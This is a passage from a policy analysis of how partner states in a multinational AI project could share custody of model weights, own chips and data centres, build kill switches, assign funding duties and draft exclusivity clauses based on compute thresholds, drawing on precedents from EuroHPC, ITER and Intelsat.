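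Sealed chips of this kind are not yet ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible but say strong physical security "could take several years". Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the design as needing research and development. He also cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and four more years to deploy them widely. A project could replace its own chips sooner than that wide deployment, but partners signing an agreement now should not assume sealed chips will be ready for their first model.

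Experts also disagree about how strong the seal must be. Ansari argues that treaties need only hardware that reveals tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras without expecting to make cheating impossible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) agrees that this is enough for checking what a chip has done, but says that controlling what it does in future requires an enclosure that disables it before an attacker gets in. Custody of weights seems to require such an enclosure, because a thief would already have the model by the time inspectors found a broken seal.

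### Splitting a model across sites

The partners could also split the model itself. A large model computes in a series of layers. A site in Montreal could hold the first half of the layers and a site in Paris the second half. Montreal would process the user's question and send its intermediate results to Paris, which would finish the calculation. Neither site would hold the whole model, so a corrupt host could steal only half of it.

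The main drawback is delay. A language model usually writes one short fragment of text at a time, and each fragment would have to go through both sites. Montreal and Paris are about 5,500 kilometres apart, and light in a fibre-optic cable covers roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so each round trip takes at least 55 milliseconds. This would add more than nine minutes to an answer that needed 10,000 fragments, including the model's reasoning. The sites could serve many users at once, so total output might not fall much, but individual users would notice the delay. It would be much shorter between two sites in neighbouring countries.

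Splitting the model also gives every site a veto, because the model stops if any part of it goes offline. The protection is weaker if one site holds most of the layers, because its owner could try to train replacements for the missing ones. That would probably cost much less than training a whole model.

### Theft, betrayal and lost shares

The number of usable copies a project should have depends on whether the partners are more worried about a hostile state stealing the newest model or the host turning on its allies. If theft is the main danger, they should keep decrypted weights in as few places as possible. Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make it harder to keep secrets. To guard against the host, the partners need a second site in another country, with enough chips to run the model.

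The danger of theft also shrinks as a model ages, because a stolen copy is worth little once anyone can download an equally capable model. A project could therefore keep its newest model under a divided key at two well-guarded sites and give every partner full copies of older ones. A partner that was suddenly cut off would lose access to the newest model but could still use the older ones.

If the key is divided, the partners may lock themselves out. Under Forethought's rule, the model becomes unusable once four founders lose or withhold their shares. Ordinary accidents are unlikely to cause this. If each founder failed to respond on one day in twenty, independently of the others, a rule requiring all nine shares would work on only 63% of days, while a rule requiring six would work on more than 99.9%. Deliberate refusals are more worrying, because governments coordinate. Four founders in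 a budget dispute could threaten to stop a model that the other five rely on for their hospitals and tax offices.

The partners could reduce this risk by requiring fewer shares to restart a model they had already approved than to move or publish its weights. Three of nine might be enough for a restart. But this arrangement is only as safe as the hardware, because three partners who combined their shares outside the protected area could decrypt the weights and keep them.

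The founders would also need to replace their key shares from time to time. If three founders left with their shares, the remaining six would all have to agree, and any one of them could stop the model. Six founders can rebuild the key and issue new shares, but they have to do it before a fourth share is lost. They should also re-encrypt the weights under a new key, although former members might still have copies of the old file, and deletion is hard to prove.

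Finally, the agreement has to specify what happens when a partner does not answer. Ansari lists this among the unsolved problems of a related idea, requiring several governments to sign electronically before a large training run could begin. He rates that idea as speculative and notes that nobody has built a prototype. An attacker can take a government's systems offline to remove its veto if silence counts as consent, or do the same to four governments to shut the model down if silence counts as refusal.

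## Who owns the chips and data centres

However the partners divide the key to the model's weights, the model has to run on machines that are located in a particular country and belong to someone. Machines are much easier to own than weights because partners can count them, share them by the rack or by the hour, and sell them when they have finished. But a government can seize them, and a partner who wins them back after a two-year lawsuit may find that they are by then of little use for training.

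The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU's supercomputing body, has written detailed rules for sharing supercomputers between states. The EU has set up 19 "AI Factories", according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. Each offers AI developers time on a supercomputer and help with using it. Some are backed by several countries. Finland's partners, for example, are Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland.

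### EuroHPC's rules for supercomputers

In EuroHPC, ownership depends on the type of machine. The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29*, added supercomputers designed for training AI.

| Machine | Owner | The most the EU pays |
|---|---|---|
| High-end | The undertaking | 50% of purchase and running costs |
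| Designed for AI | The undertaking | 50% of purchase and running costs |
| Mid-range | The undertaking and the host state or states | 35% of purchase and running costs |
| Industrial | The undertaking, alone or with companies | 35% of the purchase cost |

A "hosting entity", such as a national computing centre, runs the machine for one state or a group of states. It signs an agreement with the undertaking before anyone orders the hardware. It must provide the promised quality of service, keep the machine and its users' data secure, and have its running costs and usage records audited. Every January it sends the governing board a report on the previous year's use. The states must also show that, until the machine is transferred to a new owner or shut down, they will cover any costs the EU does not pay. The EU's Court of Justice settles disputes.

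These duties are so detailed because the undertaking owns hardware that is in the host's custody. The host's employees have the passwords, and if they took too much chip time, an audit would reveal it only afterwards.

The EU's share of chip time equals its share of the total cost, and the states that pay the rest divide the remaining time among themselves. Public bodies use the EU's time for free, and paid commercial work can take up at most 20% of it. The EU can also demand direct access for emergencies, security or defence.

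Ownership of a high-end or AI machine can pass to the host no earlier than five years after it passes its acceptance test. The host then pays the undertaking the machine's remaining value, calculated with a formula in the hosting agreement. The undertaking can instead sell the machine to someone else, or scrap it and split the cost with the host.

If the world's compute kept growing 3.3 times a year, the rate Stanford HAI estimated, a machine's share of the total would shrink almost 400-fold in the five years before the host could take it over. The EU's 2021 rules allowed one upgrade per machine, costing up to 30% of the original price. The 2024 amendment removed both limits in response to the demand for AI.

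### Dividing one machine

Suppose a machine has 10,000 chips, each available for 8,000 hours a year. It costs €300 million to buy and €40 million a year to run, for a total of €500 million over five years. The EU pays 50%, the host state pays 30%, and two other states, A and B, pay 10% each.

| Partner | Payment over five years | Chip-hours a year | Votes on selling the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
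| EU | €250 million | 40 million | 50 |
| Host | €150 million | 24 million | 30 |
| A | €50 million | 8 million | 10 |
| B | €50 million | 8 million | 10 |

The EU always has 50% of the votes, and the states share the rest in proportion to what each contributes to the machine, so the votes match the payments here only because the EU pays half. A decision to sell the machine or transfer it to the host needs 75% of the votes. The EU and the host can reach that together. Without the host, the EU and states A and B have only 70%, so the host can block a sale to anyone else.

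If the host buys the machine after five years for €30 million, the money goes to the undertaking, so A and B do not automatically get €3 million each. The undertaking distributes any surplus to its members only when it closes down.

Suppose B stops paying after two years. The undertaking's director sets a deadline, and if B misses it, the governing board decides whether to expel B or do something else. B loses its votes until it pays, and the other members do not have to cover its debt. The regulation is less clear about B's chip time, because the states in a hosting group divide their time by agreement. A sensible agreement would give B only the hours it had paid for, so the number of hours would depend on when its payments were due.

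| B's payment schedule | Paid after two years | Chip-hours earned | Already used | Left for the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million a year | €20 million | 16 million | 16 million | None |
| €30 million at the start, then €4 million a year | €38 million | 30.4 million | 16 million | 14.4 million |

The first schedule gives B more reason to stop paying, although it looks safer for the others because B loses all its remaining time as soon as it stops. Suppose renting an hour on a similar chip costs €2 in the first year and a third less each year after that. By the third year, B could rent an hour for €0.89, while its instalments work out at €1.25 per hour. Under the second schedule, B's annual payment comes to €0.50 per hour, so paying remains worthwhile until the fifth year, when the market price falls to €0.40. These prices are invented, but partners would generally do well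 to collect the purchase money at the start.

The others would still have to cover B's unpaid share of the running costs. Under the second schedule, B owes €12 million and gives up 9.6 million chip-hours. A could take over the debt and the hours, at €1.25 an hour, but it would be paying the original average price for time on an ageing machine. A would therefore probably ask for a discount, and the host might have to cover the difference to keep the machine running.

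A default by the host would be more awkward, because the regulation includes absent members' votes in the total but does not mention suspended ones. If the host's 30 suspended votes still count, the EU, A and B have 70% of the total and cannot sell the machine. If they do not count, those three have all the votes. Partners who copy this clause should specify whether suspended votes count.

### The AI gigafactories

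The EU has moved away from public ownership for its largest data centres. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000. Groups of companies and other investors would build and run them. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 EU countries had signed the joint purchasing agreement.

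*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EU to support a site in two ways. The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, in which case EuroHPC owns that share for at least five years, or it can commit to buying chip time of the same value. Either way, participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, and the private group pays the rest, including all running costs. If EuroHPC's share later passes to the private group, the EU receives the share's remaining value in chip time instead of cash.

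EuroHPC JU said in an earlier set of answers that bidders could either let the public partners co-own the equipment or sell them computing time. Its July *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) provides only for buying time, so the public partners would have a contract but would not own any of the equipment. They would not have to sell old chips, but if the operator went bankrupt, they would probably have to claim alongside its other creditors, whereas a co-owner could claim part of the equipment.

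The public partners would keep some control over each site through a body that includes the Commission and the states funding the site. The operator would need this body's consent before changing owners, moving critical assets out of the EU, or selling access to foreign customers who might threaten EU interests.

How much chip time the EU and the states will get is uncertain. The plan is for about €30 billion of investment, including up to €10 billion of public money, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. If the states match that and no more public money follows, the public share will be about 7% instead of a third. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would be equivalent to using 7,000 chips all year or the whole site for less than a month. A large training run needs many chips at once, so a shared project that relied on reserved time would have to negotiate when it could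 use its hours as well as how many it got.

The call is also running late. EuroHPC extended one deadline in November to give states time to approve their budgets, and the remaining deadlines were 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target opening date. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, and questions how far a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" will make Europe more independent.

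### Paying in equipment

Partners can also supply the hardware themselves. ITER's members contribute about nine tenths of the reactor's construction in kind, mostly as finished components. Europe is responsible for roughly 45% of the total, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States for about 9% each. The members agreed a value for each component in advance. A member that delivers one gets credit for that value, even if the component cost much more to make.

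The ITER Organization takes title to the components that members deliver. The reactor would be impossible to run if seven owners could each reclaim a piece of it. Under the founding agreement, the organisation eventually hands the facility to France, along with a fund to pay for dismantling it.

An AI project could copy the rule on title, but fixed credits would work badly for chips. A two-year-old chip is much less useful to a project trying to reach the frontier, whereas a magnet that arrives two years late is still useful. With fixed credits, a partner could deliver its chips late, after their price had fallen, and still earn full credit. The partners could prevent this by specifying the amount of computing power and reducing the credit for each month of delay. EuroHPC counts in-kind contributions towards a state's votes on a machine only if an independent expert or auditor has certified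 them beforehand.

### Belfield's joint cluster

The US-led partnership Belfield proposes would own its hardware only briefly. The partners would agree to buy the next generation of AI chips before it went on sale, because the current generation would already have buyers. They would build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. When they moved on to newer chips, they would sell or transfer the old ones to licensed companies or public agencies in the partner states.

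Belfield expects the partners to decide on a new cluster every one to two years. He compares this to CERN, which built successively larger accelerators. The partners would not have to promise hundreds of billions of dollars at the start, and could stop if the pilot failed.

Passing the old chips on to partners is the best part of the design. The chips would no longer be the best for training, but they could still run finished models, which every partner needs to do at home. A partner that had paid for 10% of a 100,000-chip cluster could take 10,000 chips instead of cash. It would need its own building, power supply and cooling, because the cluster's would stay in the United States.

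The arrangement would still leave the partners in a weak position. Belfield thinks the US government would probably make the main decisions after consulting its allies, who would have no formal vote. The allies would have to trust the US to release the old chips on time. He also suggests that chipmakers could eventually sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership, which would bring private developers into it without banning their work. He acknowledges that this would concentrate a lot of power. It would also make the partner states' licensed bodies depend on the partnership for their hardware.

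### Seizure by the host state

A host state can take control of machines it does not own by requisitioning the data centre, ordering the operator to follow instructions, or cutting off the electricity. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on scarce goods to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The owner's title did not prevent the intervention, and China's control of exports that Dutch and German industry needed seems to have mattered more.

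Legal protection like CERN's is still useful because it makes seizure more embarrassing and gives owners a claim to compensation. A protocol to the EU treaties protects EU property from seizure unless the Court of Justice authorises it, and EU regulations normally extend this protection to Joint Undertakings. But even if a court orders a government to pay for the chips, the owners won't recover the lost training time.

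Forethought proposes placing half of the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding states. This is fairly generous to the other eight founders, which would have only 15% of the equity between them. If the US government seized the American half, the other founders could keep working with the rest.

This protection is weaker than it looks because the United States already has over 70% of the world's AI compute, and after a seizure it could add American companies' machines to its half. The partners' half would also be of limited use if they divided it equally, since each of the eight would have only about 6% of the project's compute. One large site in Canada or Japan would be better for training, but the other seven partners would then depend on the host.

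### Kill switches

Forethought also proposes fitting the data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding state could use. The switches are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI, because a government has less reason to seize machines that its partners can turn off.

The threat to shut down the machines works only if the switch works. A host planning a seizure could cut the cables before anyone sent the signal. Engineers could instead design the machines to stop unless they regularly received permission to continue, but an ordinary network failure might then shut them down. A host with enough time might replace the parts that contain the switch, and the switch would not affect weights that the host had already copied to other machines. The switch is therefore better at delaying a seizure than preventing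 one, though a delay of several months could be valuable if AI were advancing very quickly.

Kill switches also create a danger, because the United States would have access to them too. It could seize the American half and turn off the other half, leaving its partners with nothing. The partners could respond by turning off the American half, but only if they acted before the United States disabled the switches there. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to act first, even if neither wanted a confrontation.

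Mistakes or hacking could also trigger a shutdown. If each of the nine founders had a 1% chance of wrongly triggering its switch in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce this to less than 0.01%. But the United States could then no longer turn off its partners' half on its own, while three partners could still turn off the American half. Washington might well reject those terms after paying for most of the project.

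A reasonable compromise would let any founder pause the machines for a day or two, but require several founders to agree on anything longer. A short pause does relatively little harm if it is a mistake, and it gives governments time to find out what is happening. The agreement would have to limit how often each founder could do this, or one of them could keep the project stopped with repeated short pauses.

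### The chip supplier's conditions

Even partners who own their machines and host them at home depend on the country that supplies the chips. The chips in Europe's new sites would still be American (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The United States can use export rules to decide who may buy them and on what terms.

Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips need a US licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). The rule covers remote use, so it can apply even if no chip goes to China.

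In a shared project, one partner's customers can therefore cause problems for all the partners. In the example above, A has 8 million chip-hours a year. If A sold them to a Chinese company and US officials considered the amount significant, the whole machine could need a licence, even though the EU, the host and B had nothing to do with the sale. The founding agreement should require the other partners' consent before any partner resells chip time. The gigafactory regulation has a similar check on foreign customers, but it protects the EU's interests, which may differ from those of the US.

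Export rules could also disrupt Belfield's plan, because moving used chips from the United States to a partner state is an export. The US government could refuse permission after the partner had paid its share. The partners could apply for export licences when they buy the chips, but a later administration might revoke the licences.

If the supplier stopped selling, installed chips would keep running, but the project could not buy the next generation and might fall well behind the frontier within a couple of years. The gigafactory regulation lets EuroHPC negotiate joint contracts for scarce components such as AI chips, which may get European buyers better prices and earlier deliveries. Those contracts would not bind the US government, and suppliers usually insist on a clause that excuses them if their government forbids the sale.

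## What the partners owe one another

The founding agreement can oblige a partner government to license chip sales to the project, and can make other benefits depend on its doing so. A chipmaker that cancels a delivery can usually blame its government, but that excuse is harder to use when the government has accepted this obligation. Partners will also owe one another money, staff and secrecy, and they may have to promise not to build rival models.

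### Money and staff

Forethought's draft treaty requires members to contribute money, services or products, but sets no amounts or dates. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so the amount they owe would depend on the cost of training, and forecasts of that cost differ widely. Extending the growth rate in the Oxford memo puts the largest training run at about $38 billion in 2030, while Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If all the paid-for shares sold at the same price, the eight founders other than the United States would owe an average of $0.8 billion each under the first forecast and $21 billion each under the second. New Zealand's GDP is roughly $260 billion a year. A small partner should therefore insist on a maximum payment, and on the right to skip a later funding round and accept a smaller share.

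Contributions in kind need similar limits. A host state that promises electricity should settle in advance whether the data centre or households get it during a winter shortage. A partner that lends engineers needs to know when they can return.

The duties on those engineers could be severe. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that scientists accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences. Non-compete clauses would also stop them from joining similar projects after they left. A treaty does not normally bind employees directly, so each partner would have to pass its own laws to impose these duties. California, home to several leading developers, generally refuses to enforce non-compete clauses. The clauses would also defeat one purpose of lending staff, because a government that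 sends engineers to a shared project usually wants them to use what they learned when they return.

### Secrecy and safety rules

Early Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data, according to Forethought. MAGIC, by contrast, would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states, because a method that makes a small model more capable could also make the largest models more dangerous. Members would receive the benefits of the research without learning how to continue it alone. This is safer, but governments would be paying for research they may never see.

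The agreement should forbid partners to pass on the model's weights and should also restrict outsiders' access to the model, because an outsider with unlimited access may be able to distil it. Partners should impose the same terms on their contractors.

Under Forethought's draft, the members would agree on a policy for safe AI development by a two-thirds vote. The draft defines a model as secure if nobody can steal it, even with a government's hackers, and nobody can realistically make it unsafe. Anyone who holds a model's weights can usually train its safeguards away, so a project that took this definition literally could hardly ever publish a capable model. Yet the draft lets the members vote to publish one.

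Belfield's proposals for national regulators could fairly easily be adapted as duties between partners. Belfield proposes that developers announce large training runs beforehand, assess the risks, report how they use their data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Regulators could later gain the power to block a run or a release.

Partners should not promise more than tests can show. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's score, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not regard its evaluations as proof that a system is safe. A duty to run agreed tests, and to stop if the results cross an agreed line, is therefore more useful than a duty to ensure safety. The agreement must also settle who bears the burden of proof. MAGIC would stop building larger models until it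 had shown that its existing ones were safe, but partners in a hurry would prefer to continue until somebody finds a danger.

### Sharing the benefits and the work

Forethought would divide profits according to how much each partner invested. MAGIC would share its benefits fairly among all members, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost little to share. General-purpose systems might later earn much larger profits, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not provide a formula for dividing them. Partners are most likely to quarrel over how to divide these later profits.

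Governments usually want a share of the work as well. The European Space Agency calls this geographical return and measures it by dividing a state's share of contracts by its share of contributions, so a state that pays 10% of the budget and gets 8% of the contracts has a return of 0.8. OCCAR, which manages joint European arms programmes, instead looks for a balance across several programmes and years. Intelsat awarded contracts in proportion to investment only if the bidders were competitive on price and quality.

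Intelsat's condition is a better model for an AI project than the European rule, which would be hard to satisfy because so much of the money would go to foreign chipmakers. If chips from outside the partnership took 60% of the budget, the partners' average return could not exceed 0.4, however they divided the rest. The partners could exclude foreign spending and calculate returns only on money spent at home, such as on buildings, data and staff. Even then, a quota could force the project to hire a weak team because its country was owed work. That would probably do more harm in AI than in rocketry, because a laboratory that falls a year behind may have little worth selling.

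### Making duties depend on one another

Partners are more likely to keep their promises if they lose something by breaking them. Belfield would allow only states with internationally certified AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. Forethought lists what allies could withhold from the United States, including lithography machines, workers and access to their markets. In return for the allies' cooperation, the United States could get priority access to new chips.

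Suppose the founding agreement let the Dutch government stop exporting lithography machines whenever Dutch users lost access to the model. An embargo would have been too slow to help in June 2026, when the cut-off lasted 19 days, because chip factories can keep using their old machines for years. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, so a long embargo would make chips scarcer for everyone, including the Dutch.

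Chip time is a closer match for model access. If half of the project's machines were outside the United States, as Forethought proposes, their hosts could stop serving American users the same day they lost access to the model themselves.

The timing of payments matters too. Suppose a partner pays €100 million a year for access worth €130 million, and the others cut it off as soon as it misses a payment.

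| Payment at the end of each | What the partner saves by not paying | Time until lost access outweighs the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Year | €100 million | 3 years 4 months |
| Quarter | €25 million | 10 months |
| Month | €8.3 million | About 3 months |

A government with an election next year might default on an annual bill to save the money, but it would have little reason to default on a monthly one. Payment in advance would remove the partner's temptation to default, but the project could then take the money and withhold access. Small, frequent exchanges limit what either side can gain by cheating, though they do not help with weights that a partner has already copied.

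### Exclusivity clauses

MAGIC has the strictest exclusivity clause of the main proposals. Nobody else in the world could train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, already on sale at the time, had used twenty times that much. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) explains that such a limit would let the consortium study how to control powerful AI without having to race anyone.

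An order for cloud companies to refuse large computing jobs would not cover developers that own their data centres, so inspectors would have to visit those data centres too. Hausenloy and colleagues also do not address whether governments would agree to the ban, and getting that agreement is the hardest part of the plan.

Forethought's version is looser. Under its draft treaty, a member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project if the project approved and the member accepted checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Smaller training runs would need no permission. The proposal's summary, however, describes a ban on frontier training outside the project.

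The project could change the limit as technology improved. That decision is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could make it alone with its 52% of the votes. It could apparently also approve a run by an American company and refuse one by a Japanese company. An exclusivity clause that one partner can waive for itself is a bad deal for the others, so they should ask to add changes to the limit and approvals of runs to the list.

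### Whether the 10²⁷ limit would catch anything

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A member of Forethought's project could therefore have trained any of those models without asking permission, using at most a tenth of the compute limit.

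An H100 chip performs very roughly 10²¹ useful operations in a month of training, which gives a sense of how large a cluster each limit would allow.

| Operations | What the figure refers to | H100s needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MAGIC's limit for everyone else | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU AI Act's threshold for models with "systemic risk" | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | More than most 2026 Claude models used | 100,000 |
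| 10²⁷ | Forethought's limit for members | 1,000,000 |

A million H100s is about 6% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total, so few members could exceed Forethought's limit quickly.

Some models may come closer to Forethought's limit. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's evidence is better for Claude, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used and says outsiders have usually guessed too high, but his evidence doesn't cover other companies. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Fable 5 might have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That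 would still be less than a third of Forethought's limit.

Any fixed limit on training compute also weakens with time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ in a year and under 3 × 10²⁵ in two. MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴, from October 2023, would now have to be about 3 × 10²¹ to have the same effect, and three H100s could reach that in a month. The trend may not hold for such small runs, but it suggests that a limit lowered repeatedly, as Hausenloy and colleagues recommend, would eventually become impossible to enforce.

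A member of a shared project could also build a cheap rival by distilling the project's best model or hiring its engineers, so the clause should restrict models of any size derived from the project's work.

### Other possible triggers

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Sacks objects that this would burden smaller developers. His objection is weaker if developers that cross the threshold only have to notify the project, since the burden comes mainly from testing and waiting for approval.

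OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which is how well it predicts text before its later training. A model that always gave the correct next fragment a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone from the testing organisation METR who thinks this is a much better guide than compute because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. A limit based on perplexity would catch a small, capable model that a compute limit missed.

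Kaplan replies that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on perplexity could push developers to put more effort into that stage. The limit is also easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to some correct continuations. They still support the idea if competent auditors check for tricks.

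Partners could instead limit the share of compute that their national developers use to improve AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen believe strict auditing could keep the measurement error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough for a general slowdown, but a small, efficient rival project could still go undetected.

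The measure closest to Forethought's worry is how much AI research is done by AI systems themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing it, and the company estimated its own figure at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders would struggle to confirm such a number. When METR examined this at Anthropic, the company withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. A partner's national developer would have the same reason to keep secrets from the shared project.

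No single measure works well, but a compute threshold combined with a capability test might. A partner could notify the project of any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, including later training, and then let a joint team test the result. The partner would need permission to keep developing or selling the model only if its abilities came close to those of the project's own model. Belfield notes that relying on tests has a drawback, because people often discover what a model can do only after training it. This is a serious weakness in a rule against dangerous models, but it matters less in a rule against competition between partners, who can still negotiate once the rival model exists.

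### Intelsat's rule on separate systems

Intelsat's interim agreements barred members from setting up regional satellite systems, and the United States wanted to keep the ban, according to Forethought. The definitive agreement of 1973 replaced the ban with a duty to consult. Under Article XIV(d), a member that wanted a separate system for international public traffic had to give Intelsat the details in advance. The Assembly of Parties then considered whether the system would interfere technically with Intelsat's or cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", and issued recommendations. Systems for domestic traffic faced a lighter test, and military systems were exempt.

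The Intelsat agreement never defined significant harm, according to a document in the space law collection of JAXA, Japan's space agency. This became awkward when five companies asked to sell satellite links between the United States and Europe or Latin America. At the time, Intelsat carried all American commercial satellite traffic between continents. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, a law review article, says the applications made the American government reconsider its aims in Intelsat.

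Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for over a decade even though its members had only a duty to consult. The cost of launching a rival system probably protected it more than that duty did. Partners in an AI project would have less of this protection because some frontier models need so little compute.

A similar clause would suit a project whose partners mainly want independence from American and Chinese suppliers. France, for instance, would be unlikely to join if it had to restrain Mistral. The clause could require notice of any national model and define harm as, for example, moving more than a tenth of a partner's promised chips or staff to that model. It would do little for a project whose partners wanted a monopoly for safety reasons, because a government could disregard the recommendations and train its model anyway.

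### Countries in good standing

Exclusivity among the nine founders would achieve little if everyone else kept training. Forethought therefore proposes benefits for countries that stay outside but remain in good standing, meaning that they have verifiably kept to the same limit on unapproved training and have not attacked members. These countries would get free equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty. They could also buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to persecute people in these countries, and to give the countries a fair share of any resources that AI makes valuable. Countries that don't meet the conditions would lose all these benefits, and members would stop trading with them in anything related to AI.

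The equity is modest. If about 190 countries shared the 10%, India would get roughly 0.9% of the project, nearly all of it because of its population, and Iceland would get less than 0.03%. AI-related trade is probably the larger attraction, though the draft does not define the term, which could now include most software.

Countries in good standing could not buy frontier chips, a right the draft reserves for members. This makes the promise easier to verify, because a country with few advanced chips cannot train much. It also leaves the country dependent on the project's servers, and the project could cut off its access. Belfield's arrangement, in which any state that accepts inspections can import chips, gives outsiders more independence but requires more inspectors.

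The offer also has the same flaw as the compute limit, because a country could train a model comparable to most of the 2026 Claude models and still keep its free shares.

Deciding whether a country is in good standing takes two thirds of the votes, but the draft does not specify a country's status before the vote. The other members have at most 48% of the votes, so the United States can block any such decision. This lets it exclude any country if countries start outside and must win approval, or protect any country from expulsion if they start in good standing. China's position might depend entirely on which starting status applies.

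### The objection that a joint project is a distraction

One critic of a "CERN for AI" argues that it would make AI safer only if rival developers also stopped, or merged into it. The critic would support that arrangement but considers it unrealistic, because the heads of the leading companies would not give up control, and even a company as far behind as Mistral would resist. Without a pause, a joint laboratory would be another developer, probably some way behind the leaders. The critic sees enforcement as the main obstacle, and so thinks governments should concentrate on a treaty that forbids the most dangerous kinds of AI, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

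The objection is right about projects that exclude the United States and China, because an exclusivity clause restrains almost nobody if the partners have no frontier developers. But many of these projects have a main purpose other than safety. Abecassis and colleagues argue for a partnership chiefly because it would protect its members' sovereignty, and a laboratory six months behind the leaders could still protect it.

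Hausenloy and colleagues accept the critic's premise, which is why MAGIC includes a worldwide ban, but they have no answer on feasibility. Forethought answers that governments that believed AGI was close might accept terms they would reject today, and that having a detailed plan ready would help. It adds that a project that included the United States could build a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. However, Forethought would pursue that lead with training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which it admits would speed up AI development. Anyone who expects the lead to be short, or doubts that the project would use it to slow down, has good reason to find the plan alarming.

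A treaty would have the same problems as an exclusivity clause, because governments would still have to decide which models to forbid and find out who was training them. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a compute threshold, audits and a network of national institutes that could pause development. It would need the same adjustments as compute became a worse guide to which models to forbid. They also describe several proposals that combine the two approaches, in which inspectors would check development above one threshold and only a joint laboratory could develop models above a higher one.

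A joint laboratory and a treaty prohibition compete for ministers' attention, and the laboratory is easier to announce. If safety is the aim, the treaty should probably come first, because a joint laboratory cannot make its rivals stop. Partners who build one anyway could still help by opening their data centres to inspectors. Other governments would then see how much inspectors can learn before agreeing to inspections themselves.

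## What happens when a partner breaks the rules

Inspectors can report a breach, but somebody else has to decide how to respond. The partners should agree on that decision procedure before training starts, while none of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

### Five kinds of breach

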